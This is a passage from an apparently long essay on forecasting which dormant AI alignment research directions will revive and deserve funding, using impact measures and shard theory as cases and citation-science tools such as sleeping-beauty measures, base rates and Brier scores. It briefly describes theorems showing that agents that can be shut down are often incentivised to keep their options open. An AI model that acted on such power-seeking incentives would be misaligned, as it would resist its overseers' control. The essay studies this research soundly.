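# Forecasting which dormant AI alignment research directions will revive and deserve support

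## What a dormant research direction is and what a forecast of revival must answer

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and on checking that they do. Its areas include teaching objectives to models and finding ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot practically evaluate, both listed in *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Lines of work in this field can become active and then go quiet within a few years. Around 2018, for example, several researchers were developing impact measures, mathematical penalties meant to stop an AI system from causing large side effects while carrying out a task. Alex Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout and invented one of these measures, worked on them from spring 2018 to June 2022. In October 2024 he wrote that the work had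 "not yet mattered" for advanced AI, but that it might eventually be useful in agents built on language models.

### Directions, lulls, dormancy and revival

A research direction is a line of work with a shared problem, a shared method and an expected route to success. The problem behind impact measures is that designers cannot list everything a system ought to leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrated it with two tasks. In one, an agent must cross a space quickly and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the other, the agent must make an omelette. It should spare the vase but break the eggs, although both are irreversible. The method is to subtract a penalty from the reward for the task, so that at each step the agent receives

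r − β·d

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline (such as the state it would be in had the agent done nothing), and β sets how much that distance counts. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the little time saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette. The measure of distance that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, relative reachability, is the average loss, across all possible states, in how easily the agent can still get to them. As for the route to success, TurnTrout hoped that a merely adequate description of the task, together with a penalty on drastic actions, would be enough to get useful work out of an AI system safely.

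Shallow Review's *Methodology*, which explains how a yearly survey of the field sorts its papers, draws the boundaries of a direction more loosely. It allows similar methods, similar aims or social ties among the researchers to define a "research agenda". The choice of definition affects whether a direction counts as revived. If someone applies the penalty formula above to a different problem, an enthusiast and a sceptic can disagree about whether impact measures have returned or the work is something new.

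A lull is a period in which a direction's publications or citations fall well below their earlier level, or never rise at all. A direction is dormant when few or no people are working on it, whatever the reason. The two do not always coincide. Gavin's 2023 review of live alignment agendas included any work he had heard of that at least one person had recently been doing. One entry, on the brain circuits behind human social instincts, had a single researcher, Steve Byrnes. The following year's list, *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024*, omitted this entry until a commenter pointed out that the research was still going on.

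Citations can also make a dormant direction look active. Impact measures were still an active topic in 2021, when the podcast AXRP (2021) devoted an episode to them. In November 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) cited two methods from this line of work, but only as related to its own, different safety mechanism. Such a citation doesn't show that anyone is developing the older idea. A revival is a lasting return of active work on a dormant direction, under its old name or a new one, so a stray paper or a steady trickle of citations doesn't count as one.

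The field keeps poor records of why research directions go dormant. Gavin complained that alignment research has "nearly no ratchet", and no common knowledge of what people have abandoned and why, or of what they have merely renamed. He wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in his five years around the field. His review recorded each agenda's aims, people, critics and money, but it had no standard entry for why people stopped. Some explanations do exist. For example, one small group that had set out to study a feared sudden jump in AI abilities had a postmortem as its listed output for 2023. Two years later, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* included a "Graveyard" of work known to be inactive, but it also listed the work without giving reasons. A funder who comes across an old idea therefore often cannot tell whether it failed or was left unfinished.

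### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A forecast of revival must separately answer whether the direction will revive, whether it would succeed if people pursued it, and whether a given funder's money would change the outcome. People tend to confuse these questions, and even a good answer to one can mislead them about the others.

TurnTrout would like AI agents to check in before they do anything drastic, and thinks his impact penalty might help train them to do so. He also concedes that it may be enough to ask the agent to check in. If agents became so important commercially that dozens of researchers returned to impact penalties, research on impact measures would have revived, but those researchers could still find that the penalty adds nothing to a plain instruction.

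Whether a dormant direction deserves funding is a separate question, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a funder can support one of two such directions.

- Direction A stopped for want of a software tool that a large company has just released. It has a 90% chance of returning within three years without help and, if people pursue it properly, a 30% chance of success. A grant would raise the chance of its return to 92%.
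- Direction B lost its only two researchers to other jobs. It has a 5% chance of returning unaided and a 10% chance of success if pursued. A grant would raise the chance that anyone pursues it properly to 80%.

The grant raises the chance of a proper attempt at A by 2 percentage points, and such an attempt has a 30% chance of success, so the grant adds 0.6 points to A's chance of success. For B, it raises the chance of a proper attempt by 75 points, and with a 10% chance of success that adds 7.5 points. Direction A is more likely to revive and is the more promising idea, but the same grant does over twelve times as much for B. This comparison assumes that the two successes would be worth the same and that timing doesn't matter. If the grant brought A's results forward by two years, and those years were important, A might be the better use of the money.

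### Why directions fall quiet

A forecast's probabilities should depend heavily on why the work stopped. Someone may have refuted the idea, or a lack of tools, data or computing power may have blocked it. Other work may have absorbed it, or its researchers may have carried on without publishing. Researchers may also have left because funding or fashion shifted to other topics.

Refutation is often partial. Between 2019 and 2022 TurnTrout built a mathematical theory of power-seeking. Its theorems show that in many settings where someone can shut an agent down, most possible reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. He now thinks the papers rest on a mistake, because they treat the reward used in training as the goal that the trained system ends up with, and he sometimes fantasises about retracting one of them. The theorems are still true, but he thinks the step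 from them to real trained systems fails. Some people also kept working toward the wider aim. Gavin counted about three people in 2023 who were still trying to predict traits such as power-seeking from formal models. After a refutation of this sort, a funder has good reason to expect failure until somebody can identify the faulty step and show a way round it.

When a specific obstacle has blocked a research direction, forecasters should watch that obstacle. TurnTrout's impact measure, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals. Applying it exactly requires calculating the best achievable score for every one of those goals, which is easy in a toy world of a few dozen squares and hard almost anywhere else. TurnTrout got a version to work in a larger simulated world in 2020, but difficulties remained, and *Challenges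 for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discussed them at length. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since adapted the penalty to language-model agents in a form that does not need those scores. A small, cheap pilot test of whether the obstacle remains may be more useful than any amount of citation analysis. However, it cannot show that the idea will succeed, and if the missing tool is developed for commercial reasons, researchers may return without grant funding.

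A research direction that companies have absorbed can look dormant even though work on it continues. Before language models took off, some academics were studying how a machine could learn what people want from their behaviour or judgements. The speaker in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* recalls that a student in her Berkeley lab was doing reinforcement learning from human feedback "before it was cool". That technique, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, later became standard for language models, and Gavin described it as an industrialised form of the older research. He estimated that very roughly a thousand people were tuning models' outputs by this and similar means. There is little here to revive, and a small grant would add little to what the companies already spend. But any part of the original idea that the companies did not take over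 could still be neglected.

Some researchers keep working without publishing. In 2023 the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had well-known people and a stated programme, but Gavin recorded its output as "Nothing public". Arb Research likewise listed three organisations in 2025, including the London company Conjecture, as active but without any public technical safety work that it knew of. Anyone who counts papers will take such a group for dormant, and may then mistake a batch of delayed papers for a revival. The remedy is to ask the researchers, as the 2025 review did for most of the agendas that seemed to have gone silent. If the work is continuing, the most useful grant may be one that pays for writing it up.

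The remaining directions are those that people stopped working on without finding anything wrong. Shard theory, which TurnTrout developed with Quintin Pope in 2022, holds that trained AI systems, like people, are better understood as having many drives triggered by different situations than as pursuing one fixed goal. TurnTrout still thinks the theory is "broadly correct" and says that its most interesting parts remain unexplored. He stopped working on it at the end of 2022 because AI was moving fast and he wanted to have a concrete effect on it, he was tired of arguing online, and a colleague had persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. A pause for these reasons is very weak evidence against the theory.

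Money would sometimes do the most good in such cases, but lack of money was not among TurnTrout's reasons for leaving, so a grant might not have kept him. Leaving was also useful. Within weeks he was working on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity, and dozens of follow-up papers came after. Paying people to return to an old idea takes them away from whatever they would otherwise have done.

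In practice, the reasons for dormancy mix. TurnTrout's account of impact measures has more to do with how AI developed than with computing best scores. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and simulated games, but it came from language. He suspects that a robot running on a language model would be unlikely to take "clean the room" so literally that it smashed the vases. If he is right, part of the original problem has gone away, which is different from the method being refuted or just going out of fashion. A forecaster who does not know which reason dominates should probably assign some probability to several.

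### Stating a forecast so that it can be scored

A forecast of revival needs a named direction, a measurable threshold, a date and a probability. Most predictions by people in the field about its directions lack at least one of these. Gavin wondered in a footnote whether the agendas of 2023 would all have been replaced again by 2028, and suspected that "a couple will still be around, this time". His prediction has a date, but it doesn't name the couple or give a probability. TurnTrout once put 65% on the claim that some version of his impact measure solves side effects for "an extremely wide class of real-world tasks", at least for agents below human ability. His prediction has a probability, but no date and no test for what counts as "extremely wide".

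When a forecast is this vague, the forecaster has to decide for himself whether it came true. In January 2023, after trying steering vectors on a few mazes, TurnTrout gave a 60% chance that they would be a big deal for language models. He later claimed credit for the forecast, pointing to a popular demonstration by the AI company Anthropic. He may well deserve it, but he also reports that he and a colleague failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with the technique, and the original wording doesn't determine which result should count.

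A better forecast might be: "In two consecutive calendar years, ending no later than 2029, at least ten papers a year will propose or test an impact penalty for language-model agents, and they will come from at least three groups with no author in common. Probability: 20%." It requires two years because a revival has to last, and three groups so that one prolific author's work doesn't count as a revival. "Propose or test" excludes papers that only cite the idea. The forecast describes the method instead of using a fixed label, so it also counts work that has changed its name.

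The threshold also has to allow for the field's growth. Shallow Review estimates that the field expands by around 20% a year. At that rate, a direction with six papers in 2026 would pass ten in 2029 just by keeping its share. A share of all alignment papers is therefore a safer threshold than a raw count, provided the same search produces both figures. Search effort can change the totals considerably. Shallow Review had about 300 links in 2024 and about 800 in 2025, when 20% growth would have given 360, and it attributes the increase both to growth in the field and to a harder search.

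A common way to score a forecast once its date has passed is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. The 20% forecast above would score 0.04 if no revival came and 0.64 if one did. A single result is almost no evidence of whether 20% was a sensible figure, but if such figures are sensible, about ten out of fifty 20% forecasts should come true.

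Success needs a separate forecast with its own test. For impact penalties, the test could be whether agents trained with the penalty make, say, half as many unapproved irreversible changes as agents that are only instructed to ask first, while finishing nearly as many tasks. The effect of funding is harder to determine because it requires one forecast of what will happen with the grant and another of what will happen without it, and only one of these outcomes can be observed for any single direction. Over many grants, a funder can score each kind of forecast on the cases where it applies. The difference in outcomes between funded and unfunded directions measures the effect of the money only if the funder did not simply choose the directions that looked most likely to revive anyway.

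## How often neglected papers and declining fields recover

A forecaster can start estimating the probability of a revival from a base rate, the share of comparable cases in which an outcome occurs. The largest datasets that could supply one cover individual papers rather than research directions. Citation researchers have tracked millions of papers and counted those that went almost unnoticed for years before becoming popular. A smaller body of work tracks the rise and fall of whole fields. Both kinds of count are easier to interpret if one knows that papers normally attract attention for only a short time.

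### How citations normally rise and fall

Researchers find much of what they read through the reference lists of other papers, so a paper with many citations tends to collect more. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price modeled this process mathematically and called it cumulative advantage. In his model, the chance that a new paper cites an older one is proportional to the older paper's existing citations. Early papers in a field therefore gain a lead that latecomers rarely overcome. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, give the example of network science, which began at the end of the 1990s. The first tenth of its papers received an average of 101 citations each, and the next tenth received 26.

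Cumulative advantage alone would make old papers ever more popular. In practice interest fades, and in most fields a paper's yearly citations peak two to seven years after publication, according to *Attention decay in science* (2015). Wang and Barabási combine both effects in a formula for the total number of citations a paper has received t years after publication:

c(t) = m·(e^(λ·Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

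Here m is the average number of references in a new paper, λ is the paper's appeal relative to others, μ sets how soon attention arrives, and σ sets how long it lasts. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 as time passes, so the paper's total citations level off at m·(e^λ − 1). With 30 references per paper and λ = 1, that is about 52 citations, however slowly they arrive. About 8,000 well-cited physics papers from 1950 to 1980 largely followed this curve when λ, μ and σ were fitted separately to each paper. Having three adjustable numbers per paper makes a good fit easier to get, but the general shape is undisputed.

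Citations to nearly every paper, good or bad, therefore fall after a few years. If researchers cited the 2018 paper on relative reachability less in 2025 than in 2021, that would be very weak evidence against impact measures.

Fading may also be reversible. *Why do some papers keep getting cited, and most don't?* (2026) describes a newer model that adds a factor for relevance, meaning how close a paper is to the subjects a community is paying attention to. If papers fade mainly because attention moves elsewhere, some should recover when it returns.

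*Stochastic dynamical model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process* (2012) reports that physics papers from 1984 with more than about 50 to 70 citations, unlike less cited ones, were still being cited 10 to 15 years later. This helps explain why citation counts can make a dormant direction look active.

### Measures of delayed recognition

Delayed recognition is the pattern of a paper that receives few citations for years and then many. van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, gave such papers the name in his title and described each with three variables:

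- **s**, the length of the sleep in years.
- **cs**, the citations during the sleep. An average of at most one a year counts as deep sleep, and between one and two a year as less deep.
- **cw**, the awakening intensity, which is the number of citations in the four years after the sleep.

He left out citations by a paper's own authors. Of about a million papers from 1988, he found 41 that slept deeply for ten years and then received 21 to 30 citations in the next four. Only seven others did better. From counts of this kind he derived an equation for the number N of sleeping beauties:

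N ∝ s^−2.7 · cs^2.5 · cw^−6.6

According to this equation, doubling the length of the sleep divides the number of such papers by about 6.5, and doubling the awakening intensity divides it by almost 100. Doubling the citations during sleep multiplies the number by nearly 6, because papers that people cite now and then are closer to ordinary ones. The equation is only a rough summary, since it gives length the same effect at every depth of sleep, whereas van Raan also reports that length matters less when the sleep is shallower.

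His most extreme case was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory in physics. It received no citations in ten years and then 64 in four. Citation researchers call the paper that draws attention to a sleeping beauty its prince. Here the prince was a paper by Joseph Polchinski, the first to cite Romans. Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon that Romans described, and a colleague then remembered the old paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. If the colleague had forgotten it, the idea would still have returned, but its revival would not have appeared in the citation record.

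Whether a paper counts as a sleeping beauty can depend on the exact thresholds. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, required at most ten citations by age ten and a tenfold increase by age twenty. In *Forsaking your own* (2025), Mir and Ausloos tested Garfield's own 1980 paper on delayed recognition. It fails his rule because it had 21 citations by 1990, 16 of them from Garfield. Without self-citations, it had ten by 2004 and gained 20 between 2007 and 2010, so Mir and Ausloos class it as a sleeping beauty by van Raan's test. That classification is debatable because the lowest class of awakening in van Raan's 2004 study starts at 21 citations.

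To avoid such cut-offs, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a single score, the beauty coefficient B. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measure how far the real history sags below that line:

B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = t_m, of (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

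where c_t is the number of citations at age t, t_m is the age at which the paper has its best year, and ℓ_t is the height of the line at age t. Dividing by c_t reduces the score of papers that received citations early. As an invented example, suppose a paper receives 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 13 citations at ages 0 to 6. The line then rises by two citations a year.

| Age t | Citations c_t | Line ℓ_t | Gap ℓ_t − c_t | Gap ÷ max(1, c_t) |
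|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to B = 21.25. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year with the widest gap, which here is age 4. A paper scores 0 if its citations grow in a straight line or peak in its first year. The highest score they found was 11,600, for a 1906 paper on adsorption that awoke in 2002.

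### How rare awakenings are

Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, searched the 450,000 research and review articles in the 1980 edition of the Science Citation Index for those that received few citations for five years and then at least 50, or ten times their journal's long-run average, in the next fifteen. They found 60, or 1.3 per 10,000. One, on yellow light from gallium nitride, had two citations up to 1992 and then 20 to 30 a year from 1996.

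Their figure is a share of all papers, including those that were popular from the start. A funder looking at a neglected idea needs the share of neglected papers that recover. *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research* (van Raan, Winnink and Bornmann, 2019) provides the data for medicine. It covers papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged at most one citation a year in their first five years. Of these, 5,247 averaged at least five a year over the next five years, and 4,281,407 did not. That is about 1 in 800, which the study rounds to one in a thousand. According to the study's yearly totals, papers with this slow start made up more than 60% of all medical papers in the period, so a slow start does little to help a forecaster distinguish one paper from another.

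Papers are less likely to awaken the longer they have been neglected. Among medical papers from 1998 to 2002, 1,568 awoke after five years and 194 after ten, a ratio of 8 to 1. The ratio was about 4 to 1 for papers from the early 1980s and 11 to 1 for those from 1989 to 1993. Van Raan and colleagues' updated equation gives sleep length an exponent of −3.0, so doubling the sleep cuts the number of awakenings eightfold. They suspect that long sleeps are becoming less common. However, awakenings after ten years also rose between the early 1980s and 1998–2002 groups, from 75 to 194. The ratio may have grown because awakenings after five years rose faster, from 291 to 1,568.

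Ke and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional". They calculated B for 22,379,244 papers from all the sciences, each cited at least once, and found that scores spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties.

The findings are compatible, because a smooth distribution can still have very few extreme cases. A paper with a B score of 33.21 is in the top 1%. A paper that nobody cites for ten years and that then receives eight citations in a single year scores 36, which is enough for the top 1%. It could still fall far short of the 50 citations that Glänzel and Garfield could require. The top thousand papers score about 318 or more. Van Raan himself pointed out in 2004 that the distribution is continuous, and his *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) describes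 a range from "mild" to "extreme" cases. The mild cases include some familiar work. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) uses B to classify the 1996 paper that introduced the lasso, now a standard statistical method, as a sleeping beauty.

A base rate for delayed recognition therefore can't be interpreted without its threshold. Wang and Barabási write that more than 7% of papers in multidisciplinary journals are sleeping beauties, and 2–3% in specialised disciplines, but they give no threshold. They may also have misread their source, which appears to be Ke and colleagues, who calculated each discipline's share of the top 0.1% of all papers, not the share of each discipline's papers that awaken.

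The stricter counts are more useful for forecasting lasting revival, because a few late citations rarely lead to more. *On the citation lifecycle of papers with delayed recognition* (Lachance and Larivière, 2014) studied papers that went ten full years without a citation. The vast majority began to decline immediately after their first citation, which was often their only one. Even dramatic awakenings tend to be brief. Ke and colleagues found that yearly citations fall quickly after the peak regardless of a paper's score, although many of the most recent awakenings had not yet peaked when the data ended.

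### Luck, slow build-ups and what an awakening proves

Some papers awaken by chance. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury simulate scientists who cite at random. One of the resulting citation histories looks like that of a paper that followed a passing trend, and another looks like that of an important discovery that came too early. They also report that Burrell, using a different statistical model, showed in 2005 that ordinary chance should produce some sleeping beauties.

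An invented example shows how chance alone can make neglected papers appear to recover. Suppose a million papers each attract an average of three citations a year, at random and at a constant rate. About 2,800 of them will receive five or fewer in their first five years. About 31 of those will then receive 25 or more in the next five, enough to meet the definition in the medical study, even though nobody has rediscovered them and all the papers are equally good. Feedback makes such chance recoveries more common. In the 2012 model of physics citations, each citation makes the next more likely, so a few chance citations can lead to many more.

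Chance of this simple kind doesn't explain the highest scores. Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citation records of the American Physical Society's journals, keeping each paper's citation total and the chronological order. The highest score in the reshuffled data was about 30, while a 1951 paper by Clarence Zener scored 1,722 in the real data. A simulation of cumulative advantage also fell well short of the highest real scores. A forecaster should therefore read little into a modest late rise in citations, but a very large one probably has a cause other than chance.

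Awakenings may also be less sudden than the name suggests. When van Raan and colleagues averaged the citation histories of medical sleeping beauties from the year 2000, they found that citations rose slowly during the sleep and then jumped. The slow rise could be an early signal, but the averaging may have produced part of it. If some papers jump in their fifth year and others in their seventh, the average climbs gradually even if no single paper does. More seriously, the researchers chose these papers because they awoke. Testing whether a slow rise predicts anything would require counting how many of the four million other quiet papers had a similar rise and then faded. Researchers who build classifiers to predict awakenings must deal with the same problem.

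Some papers that scientists rarely cite are already in use outside science. Of the 5,247 medical papers that awoke after five years, patents cited 663, including 313 while they were still dormant. Among patent-cited papers from the early 2000s, 70–80% were first cited in a patent before scientists took notice. Companies could likewise be using some alignment ideas before researchers take notice of them.

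An awakening also doesn't show that a paper was right. In 1935 Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Their paper had 82 citations in the Physical Review journals before 1990 and 515 afterwards, as Sidney Redner reports in *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review*. He attributes the surge to new interest in quantum information. Researchers in that field needed the correlations the paper describes, even though experiments had ruled out the kind of local theory Einstein hoped for. Many of the other top sleeping beauties describe useful methods, such as a formula for measuring particle sizes with X-rays or a recipe for making graphite oxide. Their citations rose, without any old dispute having to be settled first, because new groups of people needed the methods.

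### Second acts

Most dormant alignment directions attracted attention early, unlike sleeping beauties, which are papers that go largely uncited for years before being noticed. For example, researchers noticed impact measures at once, worked on them for several years and then mostly left. If such a direction revived, it would more closely resemble a second act, in which citations to a paper rise, decline and rise again. *Modeling citation dynamics of “atypical” articles* (He, Lei and Wang, 2018) found that papers that depart from the usual single rise and fall in citations are awakened articles, second acts or a combination of the two.

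The standard example of recovery is the 1957 paper in which Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperatures. The paper was immediately popular and won them a Nobel Prize in 1972. Citations then fell, reaching their lowest point in 1985. The next year, physicists discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and citations climbed again.

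The usual measures are poor at finding such cases. Van Raan's requires few citations at the start. The beauty coefficient (B) leaves out everything after a paper's best year, so it can miss a recovery. Consider an invented paper with yearly citations of 1, 13, 4, 1, 1, 5 and 9. It recovered from one citation a year to nine, but B = 0 because its best year was its second. Swapping the 13 and the 9 raises B to about 14.8. A research direction that regained two-thirds of its former popularity would be a great success for whoever had funded it through the lull, but by this score it would look like an ordinary paper in decline.

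Papers also seem more likely to have a second rise in citations than a late first one. In a large set of computer science papers, *On the categorization of scientific citation profiles in computer sciences* (2015) reports that 23.5% had several citation peaks, 25.2% had a single early peak, and only 3.7% had a single peak after at least five years. Two peaks can have a shallow dip between them, so the share of papers that revived after a real lull is probably much smaller than 23.5%. Even so, a forecaster who applied the rate of 1 in 800 to a direction that was once active would probably be too pessimistic.

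Papers often regain attention because of an outside event. *Fifty Years of ISCA* (2023), a history of a leading computer architecture conference, describes papers whose citations rose early, fell and later rose again. Two examples are a 1993 paper on transactional memory, a way of coordinating programs that run in parallel, and a 2000 paper on estimating how much power a processor uses. For decades, chip makers had been able to shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power per unit of area. When that ended, parallel computing and power consumption became pressing problems, and researchers returned to the older work. These examples come from the most-cited paper of each year, so they show how papers can regain attention but not how often they do.

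He, Lei and Wang built this idea into a model of second acts, which can also estimate from a paper's citations when the outside event happened. Wang and Barabási write that a version of the standard formula with a second peak can help predict about 90% of atypical histories. However, dating an event from the citations that followed it is much easier than foreseeing the event. For a dormant alignment direction, a forecaster can write down which change in technology would make people need it again and estimate how likely that change is.

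### From papers to topics

Even a good base rate for individual papers would not give the base rate for research directions. Suppose a direction consists of 30 dormant papers, each with a 1 in 800 chance of awakening. The chance that at least one awakens is nearly 4% if they awaken independently, but about 0.1% if they can only awaken together.

Evidence suggests that papers on the same topic tend to awaken together. In *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, Redner describes five articles on related questions about magnetic materials whose citations all surged more than 40 years after publication. One of them, Zener's 1951 paper, received 17, 7, 9 and 4 citations in its first four successive decades, and then more than 600. Ke and colleagues found that the top sleeping beauties in physics fall into a small number of topics, and that papers within each topic have very similar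 histories. In these cases the topic itself revived, so counting the papers separately would overstate the number of revivals.

A topic can also return as part of a combination. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) identifies 1,196 pairs of papers that other authors hardly ever cited together for at least ten years and then often did. Both papers were sleeping beauties in only 27 of these pairs. In most cases, researchers had known about at least one of the two papers for some time but had only recently begun to use them together. A forecaster who tracks each old paper's citations separately would miss this kind of revival.

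The people who revive a topic are often from other fields. For about 80% of Ke and colleagues' top thousand sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of friendships in a small group drew little notice for some 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test for methods of finding communities. If alignment ideas return in the same way, the first signs may appear in robotics or software engineering papers, outside any list of alignment research.

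### Whole fields

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, studied fields directly. They used 1,456,403 papers on arXiv, an online archive where authors mark each paper with subject tags, and treated each of 175 tags as a field. For each field they calculated its share of all the archive's papers in each year, and fitted a curve known as the Gumbel distribution:

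G(t) = (1/β)·e^(−x)·e^(−e^(−x)), where x = (t − α)/β

The parameter α is the time of the peak, and β sets how stretched out the curve is. The curve rises quickly and falls slowly. At 3β after the peak, a field still has about 13% of its highest share. The curve fit well for 66 of the 72 fields analysed, and after rescaling, all 72 followed the same pattern of rise and fall.

The study could not have found a revival, so it is not strong evidence that fields don't come back. Singh and colleagues kept only fields with at least ten years of activity and a single peak, at least three years from either end of the data. A field that had declined and clearly recovered would have been excluded for having more than one peak. They acknowledge this, and suggest that a model with several overlapping curves could capture different "waves" of interest. The 103 excluded fields are not a count of revivals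 either, because many could have failed one of the other conditions.

Decline in this study is also milder than dormancy. The archive doubled about every six years, so a field whose share halved over six years was still producing as many papers as before. Combinatorics, one of the fields the curve fits, has never lacked researchers. The tags are also much broader than a research direction, so dozens of directions could go dormant and revive within one tag without visibly changing its curve.

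A longer record can show recoveries. In *The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph*, Susanti and Schubotz (2026) organised more than four million mathematical publications, the oldest from 1763, by expert-assigned subject codes and keywords. Among other things, they used these data to look for what they call conceptual resurgence, comparing work on probability and logic decade by decade. Work on probability grew throughout the twentieth century. Work on logic increased sharply in the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel proved his incompleteness theorems, then went through a quieter period and grew again from the 1970s.

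The later growth in logic included fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, and work connected with computer science. The subject code was the same, but many of the questions were new. A funder who correctly predicted in 1955 that logic would return, and so paid for more work on the questions of the 1930s, might still have gained nothing from the revival.

The same database can also link papers that don't cite each other. Susanti and Schubotz give the example of two algebra papers, from 1987 and 2020, that share subject codes and a keyword. They offer such pairs as leads for historians to check, not as proof of influence. This approach would suit alignment research, where people often rename old ideas, but it depends on experts labeling papers consistently for decades.

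Susanti and Schubotz chose logic as an example of what their data can show, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how often subjects recover. Counting how many of the database's 6,734 subject codes lost, say, half their share of publications, and how many of those later regained it, would give a base rate much closer to the one a forecaster needs. That rate would still come from mathematics, where results stay true and old papers remain usable for a century. Alignment researchers work on systems that change every few months, and the papers that AI researchers cite are getting younger, so dormant alignment directions may have less time to recover.

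## Tests of whether later success can be predicted

A base rate gives every neglected paper or dormant direction the same chance of recovery. To do better, a forecaster needs signs that distinguish the few that will recover. Researchers have looked for such signs in papers, topics, grant applications and planned experiments. They report some high scores, but most of those scores come from easier tasks than the one a funder faces.

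### Classifiers for sleeping beauties

In *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017) trained a program to recognise sleeping beauties before their citations rose. They started from 178,383 computer science papers that had at least 20 citations by 2011. A paper counted as a sleeping beauty if its smoothed yearly citations stayed below a fifth of their eventual peak throughout its first ten years. This rule selected 5,086 papers, or 2.85% of the total.

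For the test, they took 2,300 sleeping beauties from 1960 to 1980 and 2,300 randomly chosen other papers from the same period. The program had 14 facts about each paper, including its number of authors, the type of venue and the mix of subfields that its citations so far had come from. Working from the record as it stood in 1980, the best version sorted the papers as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
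|---|---|---|
| 2,300 sleeping beauties | 1,046 | 1,254 |
| 2,300 other papers | 380 | 1,920 |

It identified 1,046 of the 2,300 sleeping beauties, a recall of 0.45. Of the 1,426 papers it flagged, 1,046 were sleeping beauties, a precision of 0.73. With data up to 1995, recall rose to 0.65 and precision to 0.80.

Dey and colleagues describe the 1980 result as identifying sleeping beauties immediately after publication, but the papers from 1960 were already 20 years old. For these older papers, the data available in 1980 included much of the quiet decade that defines a sleeping beauty. The sample also includes only papers that eventually reached 20 citations, which nobody could have known in 1980. The program therefore learned to distinguish late successes from other successes, but a funder needs to distinguish them from papers that will stay unread.

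The even split between the two groups flatters the precision further. The program wrongly flagged 380 of the 2,300 ordinary papers, a false-positive rate of 16.5%. Outside the test, ordinary papers vastly outnumber sleeping beauties, so the same error rate produces far more false alarms. Bayes' rule, which combines a base rate with new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged paper will awaken:

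P(awakens, given a flag) = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. With recall fixed at 0.45, the results are:

| Papers | Base rate | False-positive rate | Flagged papers that awaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balanced test set | 50% | 16.5% | 73% |
| All the papers with 20 or more citations | 2.85% | 16.5% | 7.4% |
| Neglected papers, at 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0.27% |
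| The same, with a much better classifier | 0.1% | 1% (assumed) | 4.3% |

The last row is easiest to check by counting. Of a million neglected papers, 1,000 will awaken, and the classifier flags 450 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 papers. Only 450 of the 10,440 flagged papers, about 4%, will awaken. If the base rate is 1 in 800, as in the medical data, that share rises to about 5%.

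If one paper in 23 on a list awakens, that is 43 times the rate for a random list. Such a list would be useful if checking a paper took an hour, but not if it took a researcher a year. With the false-positive rate that Dey and colleagues actually measured, papers on the list would awaken at less than three times the random rate. Once-popular directions may be more likely to revive than unread papers. If one in 20 of them revived (an invented figure), a classifier with these error rates would be right about one flagged direction in eight.

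Li, Ma and Feng (2024) built a machine-learning framework to identify breakthrough research among sleeping beauties, tested it on chemistry, and concluded that it was effective. Their abstract doesn't give error rates or the proportion of breakthroughs among the papers tested, so a funder can't use it to estimate how likely a paper the framework selects is to be a breakthrough.

### What wakes a dormant paper

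If forecasters can't tell which papers will awaken, they might still learn where to look for what triggers an awakening. Ke and colleagues' finding that the top sleeping beauties get most of their citations from other disciplines suggests watching other fields. Miura, Asatani and Sakata's *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* (2021) seems to suggest the opposite.

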